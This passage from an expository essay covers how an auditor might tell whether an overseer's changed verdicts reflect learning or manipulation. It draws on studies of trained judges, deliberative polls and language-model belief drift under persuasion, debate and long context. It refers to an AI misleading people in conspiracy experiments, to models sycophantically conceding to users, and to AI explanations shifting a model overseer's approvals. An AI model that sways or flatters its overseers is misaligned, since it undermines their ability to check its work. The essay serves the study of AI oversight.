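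The language measure tracks how close an opinion's wording is to terms such as "efficiency", "transaction costs" and "markets". The figures for conservative votes come from a sample of about 5% of cases that experts labelled by hand, so they are much less precise.

The result on agencies is less certain than its interval suggests. Ash and colleagues gave each judge's year equal weight, however few votes it contained. When they weighted every vote equally instead, the increase of 15.7 points became a decrease of 0.8, with an interval from about −6 to +4. They attribute this partly to larger effects in the early years, when there were fewer cases. The main estimate is also oddly large. Judges in the full data voted against these agencies 87% of the time, so an average judge's rate could rise by at most 13 points. Those who took the course may have started lower, or their colleagues' rates may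 have fallen, but the estimate could also be too high.

The prison result is more robust. It was positive in all 24 versions of the analysis, including those that weighted every sentence equally and those that added judges who never attended. But a statistical test could not rule out that an uneven trend from before the course explains it.

In a 2017 abstract, Ash and colleagues reported that judges picked up economics language from trained colleagues, but they found little evidence of this in the later manuscript. They still listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the findings in the abstract of a later working paper, but not in the abstract of the version published in 2026.

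Their calculation that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism since the mid-1970s is also uncertain. They multiply a 5-point effect on conservative votes in economics cases by the 40% of circuit judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. The 5-point figure is the estimate over judges' whole careers, and its interval runs from about −9 to +19. The course's share of the rise could therefore be anywhere from about −18%, meaning it reduced conservatism, to 38%.

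### Drift and concentration without an answer key

If the agency estimate is right, circuit judges moved towards their teachers' position. Law-and-economics scholars had written at length against New Deal labour law and about the hidden costs of environmental rules. As with the Go professionals, the judges' shift alone doesn't show whether their judgment got worse.

The position the courses taught on criminal sentences is unclear. They spent little time on crime, and economic reasoning about punishment can support different conclusions. A judge who wants to deter crime might impose harsher sentences to make up for the criminals the police never catch. Another might prefer fines to prison, as the economist Gary Becker did, or send fewer people to prison because of the expense to taxpayers and the harm to families. Ash and colleagues made no firm prediction before they looked at the data.

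The change among circuit judges seems concentrated in economics cases, where conservative votes rose by 30.4 points, compared with 5.9 in other cases. But the difference of 24.5 points has a margin of error of about 29 if we treat the two estimates as independent, so it could be due to chance. Two other results also fit the pattern poorly. The study shows no clear change in antitrust cases, although Manne had stressed antitrust to his donors, and prison sentences changed even though the course included little about crime.

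The courses could have affected sentencing because judges came to understand incentives well or because they adopted a bad general principle. The sentencing data show only that more people went to prison, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

Drug cases might have helped show whether judges were following the arguments or just a general mood. Friedman liked to open his lectures by arguing for the legalisation of recreational drugs, and if judges had become more lenient only where the arguments supported leniency, that would suggest they were following the arguments. The estimated rise in prison sentences was smaller for drug crimes (4.7 points) than for others (8.0), but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. Over the whole period of the data, the two increases were nearly equal, at 5.1 and 5.7 points.

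### Appeals, citations and promotions

Without an answer key, researchers need a substitute, such as how often parties appeal. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with basic economic training than those by untrained judges. Wright had explained the reasoning in a 2008 Truth on the Market blog post with the same title. A party that appeals presumably thinks the judge got the economics wrong, so fewer appeals suggest fewer mistakes.

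This is some evidence for learning, because losing parties have money at stake and lawyers who look for errors. But they also consider their chances, which depend on who will hear the appeal. By the late 1990s, about half of circuit cases had a judge on the panel who had taken the course. A company that lost on economic grounds might decide not to appeal because it expected the next judges to reason the same way, even if the reasoning was bad. Researchers faced the same problem when they scored Go players using the kind of program the players had trained with.

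Reversals would be a better measure of how good a judge's decisions are than appeals, but they have the same weakness, since a reversal shows only that higher judges disagreed. Circuit judges are also very rarely reversed, because about 98% of circuit decisions are final and the Supreme Court chooses which of the others to hear.

Citations and promotions are no clearer as evidence. Other judges did not cite a judge's opinions more after she took the course. Trained district judges were more likely than their colleagues to rise to a circuit court, by 4.8 to 8.4 percentage points depending on the adjustments, but only Republican presidents clearly favoured them. Presidents choose judges partly for how they expect them to rule, so a promotion may reward the same change in views that an auditor is trying to evaluate.

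### The case that judges learned

Before the course, many judges had probably imposed costs without noticing them. Judges see the workers, companies and agencies that come before them, but not the customers who will pay higher prices or the people a firm will not hire. The economist Harold Demsetz told one class of judges that the consumer "isn't there in front of you with his lawyer". Most people would agree that a judge who begins to consider these absent people has improved her judgment, even if she then rules more often for companies.

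Economics may also have replaced a worse way of deciding cases. Circuit Judge Grady Jolly wrote that when the law is unclear, a judge tends to favour whichever party he sympathises with, and that the course gave him a more principled basis for close cases. District Judge Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he still left the course weighing what a social good costs against what it achieves. He had good reason to resist his teachers, so his change of mind is hard to attribute to flattery or shared politics.

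A contributor to Econlib, an economics website, argues, based on the published study, that the classes enabled judges to understand expert testimony, which improved their rulings and made them rely less on non-judicial factors. He discloses that he attended a programme for economics professors run by the same centre.

Two facts are hard to reconcile with his argument. Judges used more economic concepts after the course but no more statistical language, although they would need statistics most to follow an expert's data. And Henry Butler, a former director, used to tell each class that if they were doing their job right, "there really should not be many different results" in their cases. By Butler's account, a large shift in results means the judges had been doing something wrong, either before the course or after it. The testimonials don't show which, since people in the conspiracy experiments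 reported learning more from the AI that misled them.

### The case that sponsors moved the law

Companies that often faced regulators in court paid to bring judges to a resort, where persuasive teachers spent two weeks on what regulation costs and how markets can work without it. The sponsors did not need anyone to lie. The economist Armen Alchian told a class that if he could instantly clean the air over Los Angeles, he wouldn't, because poor residents would lose the low rents that came with bad air. The rents are a real consideration, but a judge also needs to know how the air affects the residents' lungs.

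After the lectures, the centre kept mailing material to judges and inviting them to further events. Among Republican appointees, those who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. In *As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, Naidu and Ash (2018) call the training and involvement of judges the movement's "most profitable gambit".

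Ash and colleagues use a model of persuasion by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica to explain how even an honest course could have had this effect. In a version with invented figures, a judge believes that 30 in every 100 regulations cost more than they are worth, and she strikes one down only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it does. Without further evidence, she upholds all 100 and makes 30 mistakes.

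An economist who dislikes regulation now chooses a method of analysis and commits to reporting whatever it finds. The method flags all 30 bad regulations, but it also flags 30 of the 70 good ones. The judge knows this, so she treats a flagged regulation as 50% likely to be bad and strikes it down. She strikes down 60 regulations, 30 of them good, so she still makes 30 mistakes.

The economist has reported every result truthfully and the judge has reasoned correctly, yet her verdicts have moved a long way towards his side without becoming more accurate. Her average opinion is still 30%, because she thinks the 60 flagged regulations are 50% likely to be bad and the other 40 are certainly good. The rule that a person can't expect her own opinion to drift therefore does not prevent her yes-or-no verdicts from drifting.

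### Agreement on the data

The *In These Times* article "This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative" does not dispute the study's estimates, and treats an earlier version of the study as proof that conservative donors got a huge return on their money. Econlib does not dispute the estimates either, but treats the published version as support for teaching judges economics.

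In 1993, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted companies to pay for a new water supply after pollution reached the groundwater. Judge Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" and objected to its unrestrained spending. One reader may think he asked, as any judge should, whether the remedy was worth its price, while another may think he excused polluters from paying. Both can agree on every fact about Jolly's training and voting record, including that he would have ruled differently without the course.

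Who paid for the course matters more to whether judges were manipulated than to whether their judgment was corrupted, since even selfish sponsors may fund lessons that improve judges' work. Ash and colleagues leave the evaluation open, writing that it probably depends on how efficient one thinks the law-and-economics interpretations are and how sound one thinks legal reasoning was before the courses.

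Those who think the judges learned should become less confident if independent studies found that most of the regulations the trained judges struck down were worth their cost, or that the additional prison sentences prevented very little crime. Those who think the sponsors shifted the law should become less confident if trained judges also followed economics where it hurt business. For example, Demsetz taught that ordinary damages may not deter wrongdoers who are unlikely to be caught. If trained judges began to award higher damages against companies that had hidden their misconduct, they would be applying a lesson that few of the sponsors can have wanted.

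A second course would provide a more direct test. Suppose that trade unions paid for two weeks of equally rigorous teaching on workplace injuries and the bargaining power of employers, and that organisers randomly assigned judges to one course or the other. If the two groups moved equally far in opposite directions, the course closer to the truth would have been no more persuasive than the other. That would count against the claim that the first course persuaded judges because it was right. A difference in how far the groups moved would be harder to interpret, as it would be for the insurance company's two groups of reviewers.

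None of this evidence would change the mind of someone who believes that Congress passed the labour laws to protect workers even where the protection costs more than it is worth, and that a judge must enforce that choice. A study showing that the trained judges weighed costs and benefits perfectly would not reassure him, because he thinks weighing them was never the judges' job.

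## Groups that reflected separately on the same question

Failed reproduction, the last of the four signs, relies on the idea that if an overseer changed her mind for good reasons, other people who reflect carefully without the AI should tend to reach the same verdicts. In the case of the judges, nobody asked a second group to spend two weeks thinking about regulation without the economists. If someone had, and that group had also begun to vote against agencies more often, we would have more reason to believe that the first group had responded to good arguments.

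The test works only if careful reflection gives a fairly stable answer. If separate groups reflect on the same question and reach very different answers, a company can get the answer it prefers by choosing the group. In experiments where groups of citizens discussed the same issues separately, the groups' views mostly shifted in the same direction in Texas but moved apart in Colorado.

### Eight polls on electricity in Texas

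The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it knew more. Organisers question a random sample of people, invite them to a weekend of discussion and ask the same questions again at the end. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities serving parts of Texas each held one, because the state regulator required them to consider their customers' preferences when planning supply.

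*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes how the polls were run. For each poll, interviewers questioned roughly 800 to 1,500 people by telephone, and between 170 and 232 of them attended the event. Participants first received a briefing booklet that a committee had agreed was fair. The committee included consumer groups, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users. At the event, participants talked in randomly assigned groups of 12 to 20 with a trained moderator, and put questions to panels of experts.

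Only about 8% of the people the organisers tried to reach took part. Participants differed significantly from the other interviewees on 6% of the policy questions, about what chance would produce. But this comparison leaves out people who never agreed to an interview.

Across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay extra for wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84%. Fishkin called a shift that large "an earthquake in public opinion" (The Texas Tribune, 2013). In Houston, most participants were at first unwilling to pay anything extra, but afterwards most would pay at least $6.50 a month (UT Austin, 1998).

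Whether support for renewable energy rose or fell depends on which question people were asked. Participants were also asked which option their utility should pursue first, and before the events more than half chose renewables. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) found that this share fell in many of the polls, while the share choosing efficiency rose in all eight. Participants had apparently learned that wind and solar could not yet meet all of a utility's needs, and that using less electricity was cheap. In Houston, 58% still chose renewables first, compared with 20% for efficiency, according to the environmental group EDF.

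The first three polls used very similar questionnaires, so their results are the easiest to compare. The table gives average support before and after each event, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing need through efficiency | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Using renewables | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Building fossil-fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
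| Buying power from elsewhere | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.44 |
| Competition between utilities | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.38 |

Each of the five averages moved in the same direction in all three places. Luskin and colleagues also found no individual question with a significant rise in one of these polls and a significant fall in another. *What Texans want from their electric utility*, a conference paper on all eight polls, calls the trends "strikingly consistent".

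But the groups reached different views. Support for fossil-fuel plants differed by at most 0.02 between the three polls beforehand and by up to 0.14 afterwards. The gap in support for buying power from elsewhere grew from zero to 0.18. Judging by the published averages, the polls finished further apart than they began on nine of the eleven topics measured. Some of this divergence may be reasonable, since imported power may suit one region better than another.

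It matters to an auditor whether separate groups end up in the same place or only move in the same direction. Suppose an AI had moved someone's support for fossil-fuel plants from 0.45 to 0.64. The people who reflected in Corpus Christi moved just as far. Those in Shreveport moved only 0.06, so compared with them, about two-thirds of the person's change would look unexplained.

### What the polls had in common

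Similar results from eight events are impressive only if the events were fairly independent. Luskin and colleagues worried that an eloquent speaker might have swayed a whole room, but no single speaker can explain the pattern, because 231 experts appeared across the series, 141 of them at only one poll and none at all eight. The changes also seem to have lasted. More than a year after the Corpus Christi poll, the utility asked the poll's participants about adding 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills for a wind farm, and Lehr and colleagues report that the participants found this acceptable.

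The briefing materials are harder to rule out. Each poll had its own committee, but the committees drew on the same kinds of interest groups, and many committee members also sat on the expert panels. Each event opened with a video that repeated the main arguments. If all the committees had accepted the same mistaken estimate of what wind power cost, every group would have learned it.

The table's last row suggests how much the agenda can matter. Support for competition fell in all three early polls, where the booklets, discussions and experts barely touched on deregulation, so participants heard little of the case for or against competition. By the later five polls, deregulation had become a serious political issue and the materials dealt with it directly. Support then rose in some polls and fell in others, mostly by too little to be significant. The change in the political climate may also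 have contributed to the difference.

The Texas polls had no control groups. A few of the larger Deliberative Polls also asked people who did not attend the same questions at about the same times. These comparisons help rule out the possibility that the news changed everyone's mind. They can't show which part of the event changed participants' minds, because the event combined the booklet, the experts and the discussion.

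An organiser could separate these by asking two committees that had no contact with each other to write booklets, then assigning the booklets to groups at random. If people's final views depended on which booklet they had read, the booklets would explain at least part of the change. If both sets of groups moved the same way, a mistake in one booklet could not explain the change. The insurance company could do this with the case of the omitted clause, for example by having claims managers write one account and customer advocates the other.

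### Like-minded groups in Colorado

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2006), Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie brought together 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed the same three issues: global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three, the people from Boulder became more liberal and the people from Colorado Springs more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. The members of each group also agreed more with one another after the discussion.

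Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that the views people gave anonymously also became more extreme and more alike. Politeness could explain some of this change, but probably not all of it.

People may have changed their views because they wanted the approval of others in their group, or because of the arguments they heard. In a group of liberals, most of the arguments will favour the liberal side, so someone who weighs each one fairly will still become more liberal. Her mistake would be to forget that the group was one-sided. People who hear an AI argue one side of a conspiracy theory, without knowing that it was told to, are in a similar position.

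The experiment was small, and no group mixed people from the two cities, so it can't show what the same people would have concluded in mixed groups. But it does show that an auditor's choice of reflective group can decide the result. Suppose an AI had persuaded an overseer to think less of affirmative action. The groups in Colorado Springs would have reproduced that change without the AI. The groups in Boulder would have moved the other way, so an auditor who picked them would have found that the change failed to reproduce.

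Fishkin's answer to findings of this kind is that the effect depends on how the discussion is designed. *Deliberative Distortions?*, which he co-wrote with Luskin, Sood and others, examined 372 small groups from 21 Deliberative Polls. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. The group's average view moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of these pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean shift was 0.022 towards the middle. Individuals still changed their opinions, by about 0.2 on average.

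The researchers accept that other kinds of discussion can make people much more extreme. They attribute their own results partly to random assignment, which puts people with different views in the same group, and partly to balanced booklets and moderators. They also do not ask groups to reach agreement, and they discourage shows of hands, which might tempt people to join the larger side. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and credited the setting and the materials. The two sides therefore agree on much of the evidence, and differ more over which sort of discussion people are likely to have when nobody has designed it.

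A later national poll in the United States fits Fishkin's account. Colorado Politics (2026), citing one of Fishkin's books, reports that support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried about taxes and crime, and Fishkin writes that the discussions made clear that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Support among Democrats for automatically enrolling everyone in a more generous version of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, also fell, from 70% to 56%.

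These results counter the claim that discussion drives people to extremes, but they don't show that it leads people to the right answer. If a slanted booklet pushed every group towards the same policy, groups that started out opposed would move towards the middle and those already in favour would move towards the extreme. The overall rate of movement towards the extreme could still be close to half. Luskin, Sood and colleagues say that deliberation should bring people closer to the views they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, but acknowledge that nobody knows what those views are. Fishkin also has a stake in the method, since he invented it and the centre he directed in the 1990s received trademark fees to fund its research.

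### When reflection repeats a mistake or misses a discovery

Failed reproduction can mislead an auditor in two ways. Reflection can reproduce a mistake, so a corrupted overseer looks sound. It can also fail to reproduce a discovery, so an overseer who learned something looks corrupted. The value of the sign depends on how often each happens:

likelihood ratio of failed reproduction = (100% − share of corrupted changes that reflection reproduces) ÷ share of genuine learning that it fails to reproduce

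Suppose that reflection reproduces 20% of corrupted changes and misses 60% of genuine learning. Failed reproduction is then 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3, times as likely for a corrupted change as for genuine learning, which raises a 20% prior probability of corruption to only 25%. If reflection missed just 10% of genuine learning, the ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise to 67%. If the two error rates add up to 100%, failed reproduction is equally likely in both cases and provides no evidence of corruption. The Texas and Colorado results can't be used to estimate the real percentages, because nobody has established which of the changed opinions were right.

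Groups that reflect separately are still likely to make the same mistake if they share a source. The Texas polls were well run and used booklets that every side had approved. Participants improved on 23 of 28 factual questions but got significantly worse on three. In Shreveport, the share who knew which kind of customer used the most electricity, which they could have looked up, fell from 53% to 40%. In Houston, it fell from 70% to 58%.

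Adding more groups does little to solve this problem. Imagine a yes-or-no question and a booklet with a 10% chance of being slanted enough to mislead every group that reads it. With a sound booklet, each group still goes wrong 20% of the time. The chance that any one group goes wrong is

10% + 90% × 20% = 28%

Because all eight groups read the same booklet, all eight go wrong slightly more than 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, with each group still going wrong 28% of the time, that would happen about once in 26,000 times. Going from one group to two lowers the chance that every group goes wrong from 28% to 13.6%. The other six groups lower it only a little more, so a company would learn more by adding a second booklet than by adding a ninth group.

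Online discussion makes it inexpensive to add more groups. Democracy Journal describes a Deliberative Poll with an automated moderator that gives each speaker a minute and moves the conversation on, which allows thousands of people to deliberate at once. If such software also summarised the arguments, all the groups would share another source, and perhaps another exposure to AI.

Groups can also share a bias without sharing any materials. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. After discussion, the juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gives people arguing for a higher award an advantage in discussion. There is no known correct amount for damages, so the higher awards may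 have been better. But if the advantage comes from how arguments sound rather than how good they are, hundreds of juries will agree for a reason unrelated to the case.

This could easily happen at the insurance company. Suppose people find it easier to argue for leniency when the employee who wrote the reply is a colleague and the customer is only a name in a file. Panel after panel of staff might then come to accept the omission, with no AI involved. An auditor would conclude that the overseer's new view survives reflection, even though the panels had shown only that people who work for an insurer tend to come to accept such omissions.

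People reflecting on a question can miss a discovery when the decisive step is hard to find. Someone asked whether 8,633 is prime may try a few small divisors and conclude that it is. But 8,633 = 89 × 97, which anyone shown the two factors can check in a minute. A group that tried hard and found no factor would have failed to reproduce a correct answer. Some mathematical proofs similarly depend on an unexpected idea that few people would think of but many can follow.

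This error will probably become more common as AI systems get better at finding steps that people would have missed. As they do, people's failure to reach an AI's conclusion on their own becomes weaker evidence of manipulation. An auditor who required people to reproduce each conclusion unaided would accept only what the overseers could have worked out without the AI.

### Finding a conclusion and endorsing it

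One remedy is to ask whether fresh reviewers accept the conclusion after reading the AI's argument and the best reply to it. This endorsement test shows whether the argument holds up against criticism. In an unaided test, reviewers get the cases and the facts but aren't told what the AI argued, which shows whether people who think about the cases can reach the conclusion themselves.

Only the unaided version fits the original definition of independent reflection, because the other version reintroduces the AI's argument. A Deliberative Poll is somewhere between the two. Experts and booklets told the Texans that efficiency was cheap, other experts had the chance to object, and the Texans mostly accepted the claim. The Colorado groups were closer to unaided reflection, since they depended more on what people like themselves could think of. The contrast between Texas and Colorado is therefore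 partly between endorsing a view after a balanced hearing and arriving at one without such a hearing.

The two tests can work well together. In the example of 100 overseers whose verdicts changed, 20 were corrupted and 80 were learners. With error rates of 20% and 60%, unaided reviewers fail to reproduce the changes of 16 corrupted overseers and 48 learners. The company then gives those 64 changes to new reviewers, along with the AI's arguments and the best replies. Suppose these reviewers reject 12 of the 16 corrupted changes and 6 of the 48 sound ones. A change that fails both tests has a 67% chance (12 in 18) of being corrupt. If the new reviewers endorse a change that failed the unaided test, the chance is about 9% (4 in 46).

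The second test is weaker if the AI's arguments also mislead the reviewers. If the reviewers rejected only 4 of the 16 corrupted changes, a change that failed both tests would have a 4 in 10 chance of being corrupt. Dai worried about arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, and everyone who reads such an argument may endorse it for the same bad reason as the original overseer. The unaided version misses discoveries, but it is still worth running because it keeps that argument away from the reviewers.

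The result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reply. In the conspiracy experiments, a point-by-point rebuttal more than reversed the misleading AI's effect. A weak reply would have left more people convinced. But a reply much more skilful than the original argument can also talk people out of something true, so the company should look for critics about as capable as the AI. If the critic is a second AI, it should not be a copy of the first, because both may overlook the same flaw.

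The company can roughly estimate the error rates by running both tests on questions with known answers. It could give reviewers true and false claims about policy wording, with an argument and a reply for each, and count how often they endorse the false ones and reject the true ones. As with audit scores, the results might not carry over to questions about honesty. If the overseer is a model, a fresh copy can replace the unaided reviewers. In either case, someone has to decide what counts as good reflection and which reply is best.

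A company can also learn more by asking reviewers for their reasons as well as their verdicts. Suppose one panel, which has read none of the AI's explanations, rejects the replies about the flooded cellar and the burst pipe as lies. A second panel reads the AI's argument that withholding information differs from lying, along with the strongest objection to it. Its members accept the distinction but still reject both replies, because each customer lost money that he could have claimed. The overseer would then have learned something true about lying and still been wrong to approve the reply in June.

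## Language models compared with fresh copies of themselves

Suppose the insurance company's overseer is a language model. The company saves a copy of the model before it reads any of the system's explanations. After the model has read several hundred of them, the company gives both versions the cases of the flooded cellar and the burst pipe.

Studies of people never have an unexposed reference as good as a saved copy of a model. The Go professionals grew older during the comparison, the judges chose whether to take the economics course, and more than a quarter of those who joined the news study left early. A saved model doesn't age, choose its own treatment or drop out. If each case gets a new conversation, it also has no memory of earlier answers, whereas a person who rejected a reply in January may reject a similar one in June just to be consistent.

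The company can also test the overseer in the middle of its work. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied long programming sessions at up to 12 points, questioned each copy and then discarded it, so that the questions couldn't affect the rest of the session. They measured the model's manner rather than its verdicts, for example whether it claimed to have a favourite programming language. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models sounded less like the usual assistant than they did after meaningless filler of the same length, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

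One answer from each version is not enough, because a model's answers vary from run to run. An overseer that approves a certain reply in 70% of runs will contradict itself in 2 × 70% × 30% = 42% of pairs of runs, with no exposure at all. The company should therefore run each version many times and compare the rates:

effect of exposure = approval rate of exposed copies − approval rate of fresh copies

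### Changes in the conversation and changes in the weights

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. When a model acting as overseer reads an explanation during a conversation, its weights stay the same, but the explanation becomes part of its context, the text it uses to produce its next answer. Starting a new conversation removes the effect, unless a memory feature carries notes across. For this kind of exposure, a fresh copy is the same model with an empty conversation.

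If the company instead trains the overseer further on the explanations, the weights change and the effect carries over into every later conversation, so the company needs the old weights for its comparison. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models before and after such training. After training, the models chose the belief behind the reactions more often on kinds of question that the training had not covered, by about 19 to 22 percentage points on average. The researchers also trained models on neutral material to separate the effect of the belief from that of further training in general.

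Reports sometimes blur the difference between training a model on a text and putting the text in its context. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), by the researcher Jiayi Geng, opens with Grok 4 "being trained" on 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. In the study it describes, Grok 4 only had the text in its context.

### What discussion and reading changed

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and asked the question again.

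Four models from different developers discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries (requests that one model had answered and another had refused) in pairs. In a debate, each model defended a side. In a persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's initial answer with an assigned technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading task, six models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive political writing and then answered 51 survey questions. In a research task, the models searched for material themselves and took notes.

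Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements or rate its agreement from 0 to 100. They measured behaviour by giving it a task in which each action implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the chosen action reflected. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

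| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
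| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

In debate, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated beliefs, while the reverse was true for GPT-5. An auditor should therefore check what the overseer approves and rejects, rather than rely on asking whether it still holds its old view.

The main results don't include how often answers changed with no exposure. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs after research, which suggests that it answers the political questions consistently and that most of the 13.5% it changed after reading reflected a real effect. There is no similar check for the moral dilemmas. The persuader always argued against the model's first answer, so if that answer was unusual for the model, the second would tend to move toward the persuader's position even without persuasion.

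Counting changed answers also doesn't show their direction. Claude changed 18.4% of its answers after reading, but on balance it moved only 4.5 points towards the text's position, whether the text was conservative or progressive. If it changed equally often after both kinds of text, about 11.5% of its answers moved towards the text and 7% moved away. Some of the changes must have been noise or reactions against the author.

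Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to what the texts said about each issue. They blanked out the sentences most closely related to a survey question and found no consistent reduction in the changes to the models' answers. On ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were blanked out. This looks more like absorbing a general outlook than weighing reasons about gun control or abortion. But 200 sentences may be only about 5% of an 80,000-word text, and a general principle stated elsewhere in the text can be a good reason to change several specific views.

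*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) shows why the first measurement should come before any exposure. In 300 five-turn conversations between ten models and simulated users, the model kept the same position from the first turn to the last only 31.5% of the time. When the user took a side, the model started with a different position and ended up agreeing with the user in 44.0% of conversations. But when users argued indirectly, the models conceded the users' arguments in the first reply, so their positions had little room to shift further. Comparing later replies with that first one would miss most of the effect, which a comparison with a fresh copy would reveal.

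For the same reason, a model that continues from another model's transcript is not a fresh copy, even if it is new to the job. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns that an agent continuing another agent's work can inherit its drift through the context.

### What a neutral text can do

An overseer exposed to an AI's arguments has also read a long text and given many verdicts, and any of these could change its answers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve model judges on code, online comments and meals, presenting each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier items whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Nobody argued for any answer, but the earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by more on items where the model was unsure. Temkit describes the verdicts as following the earlier ones, but the average score is negative, which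 by his own definition would mean the opposite. The direction of the effect is therefore less clear than its size.

A control can also create the drift it is supposed to rule out. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) originally reported that a model's behaviour drifted as its context grew longer, but a note added in revision attributes the drift to the repetitive text that filled the context. Drift also depends on the subject. In the conversations examined in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models moved far from their usual character when discussing therapy or philosophy but only slightly when discussing coding or writing. An insurance overseer that reads about honesty is probably closer to the philosophical case, so a control text about plumbing might not be enough.

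The company could compare three groups of copies. One would start fresh, another would read the AI's explanations, and the third would read a varied, neutral text of the same length about honesty in insurance, with the same number of approvals along the way. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) suggests a way to check the measurement. Its researchers gave models meaningless filler, which should cause no drift, and accounts of major life events, which should cause a lot.

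### Computing the four signs

To measure drift, the company would randomly choose which side the AI argues to each copy, as in the conspiracy experiments, and compare both groups with fresh copies. Geng and colleagues did not randomise the side in their persuasion task, though their models read texts from both political camps.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models of differing skill write arguments for either party in 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Twenty model judges then decided the cases, with the advocates assigned to sides at random. If only the merits had mattered, each advocate would have won half of its cases. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of cases, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90%. The results show that the advocates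 affected the decisions, but without an answer key they don't show whether the advocates led judges to wrong ones.

When the answers are known, some models are persuaded little more by true messages than by false ones. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested this in *Werewolf*, a game in which some players secretly work against the village. Models that trusted an accuser moved about as far against the accused when the accuser was on the honest side (0.94) as when the accuser was not (0.96). *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) tested messages about four claims and found that models always answered correctly after messages for the correct side, but only 0% to 17% of the time after messages for the wrong side.

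To measure concentration, the company would expose some copies to explanations about water damage and others to explanations about theft, then test all of them on both:

concentration = change on discussed cases − change on undiscussed cases

Choosing the discussed topic at random prevents natural instability in judgments about that topic from being mistaken for an effect of the discussion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed a similar test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They divided each of ten scientific and technological topics into ten subtopics, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate one subtopic, and questioned the judge about another. Human judges' accuracy on the undebated subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. None of these studies randomised the discussed topic and compared the two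 changes as the formula requires.

Carro and colleagues scored model judges on items with checkable answers. After debates on the same question, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was just short of statistical significance. The same kind of exposure may therefore help one overseer and harm another. Because both sides had a debater, these results can't show how months of one-sided explanations would affect a judge.

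A fall in accuracy also has to be compared with any fall in the neutral group. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 79.4% to 22.4% when its context contained a false statement. But every model tested also lost accuracy after true statements, and accuracy fell even after a model's own earlier answers. So, as in the news study, a fall in accuracy alone would not show that the overseer had read falsehoods.

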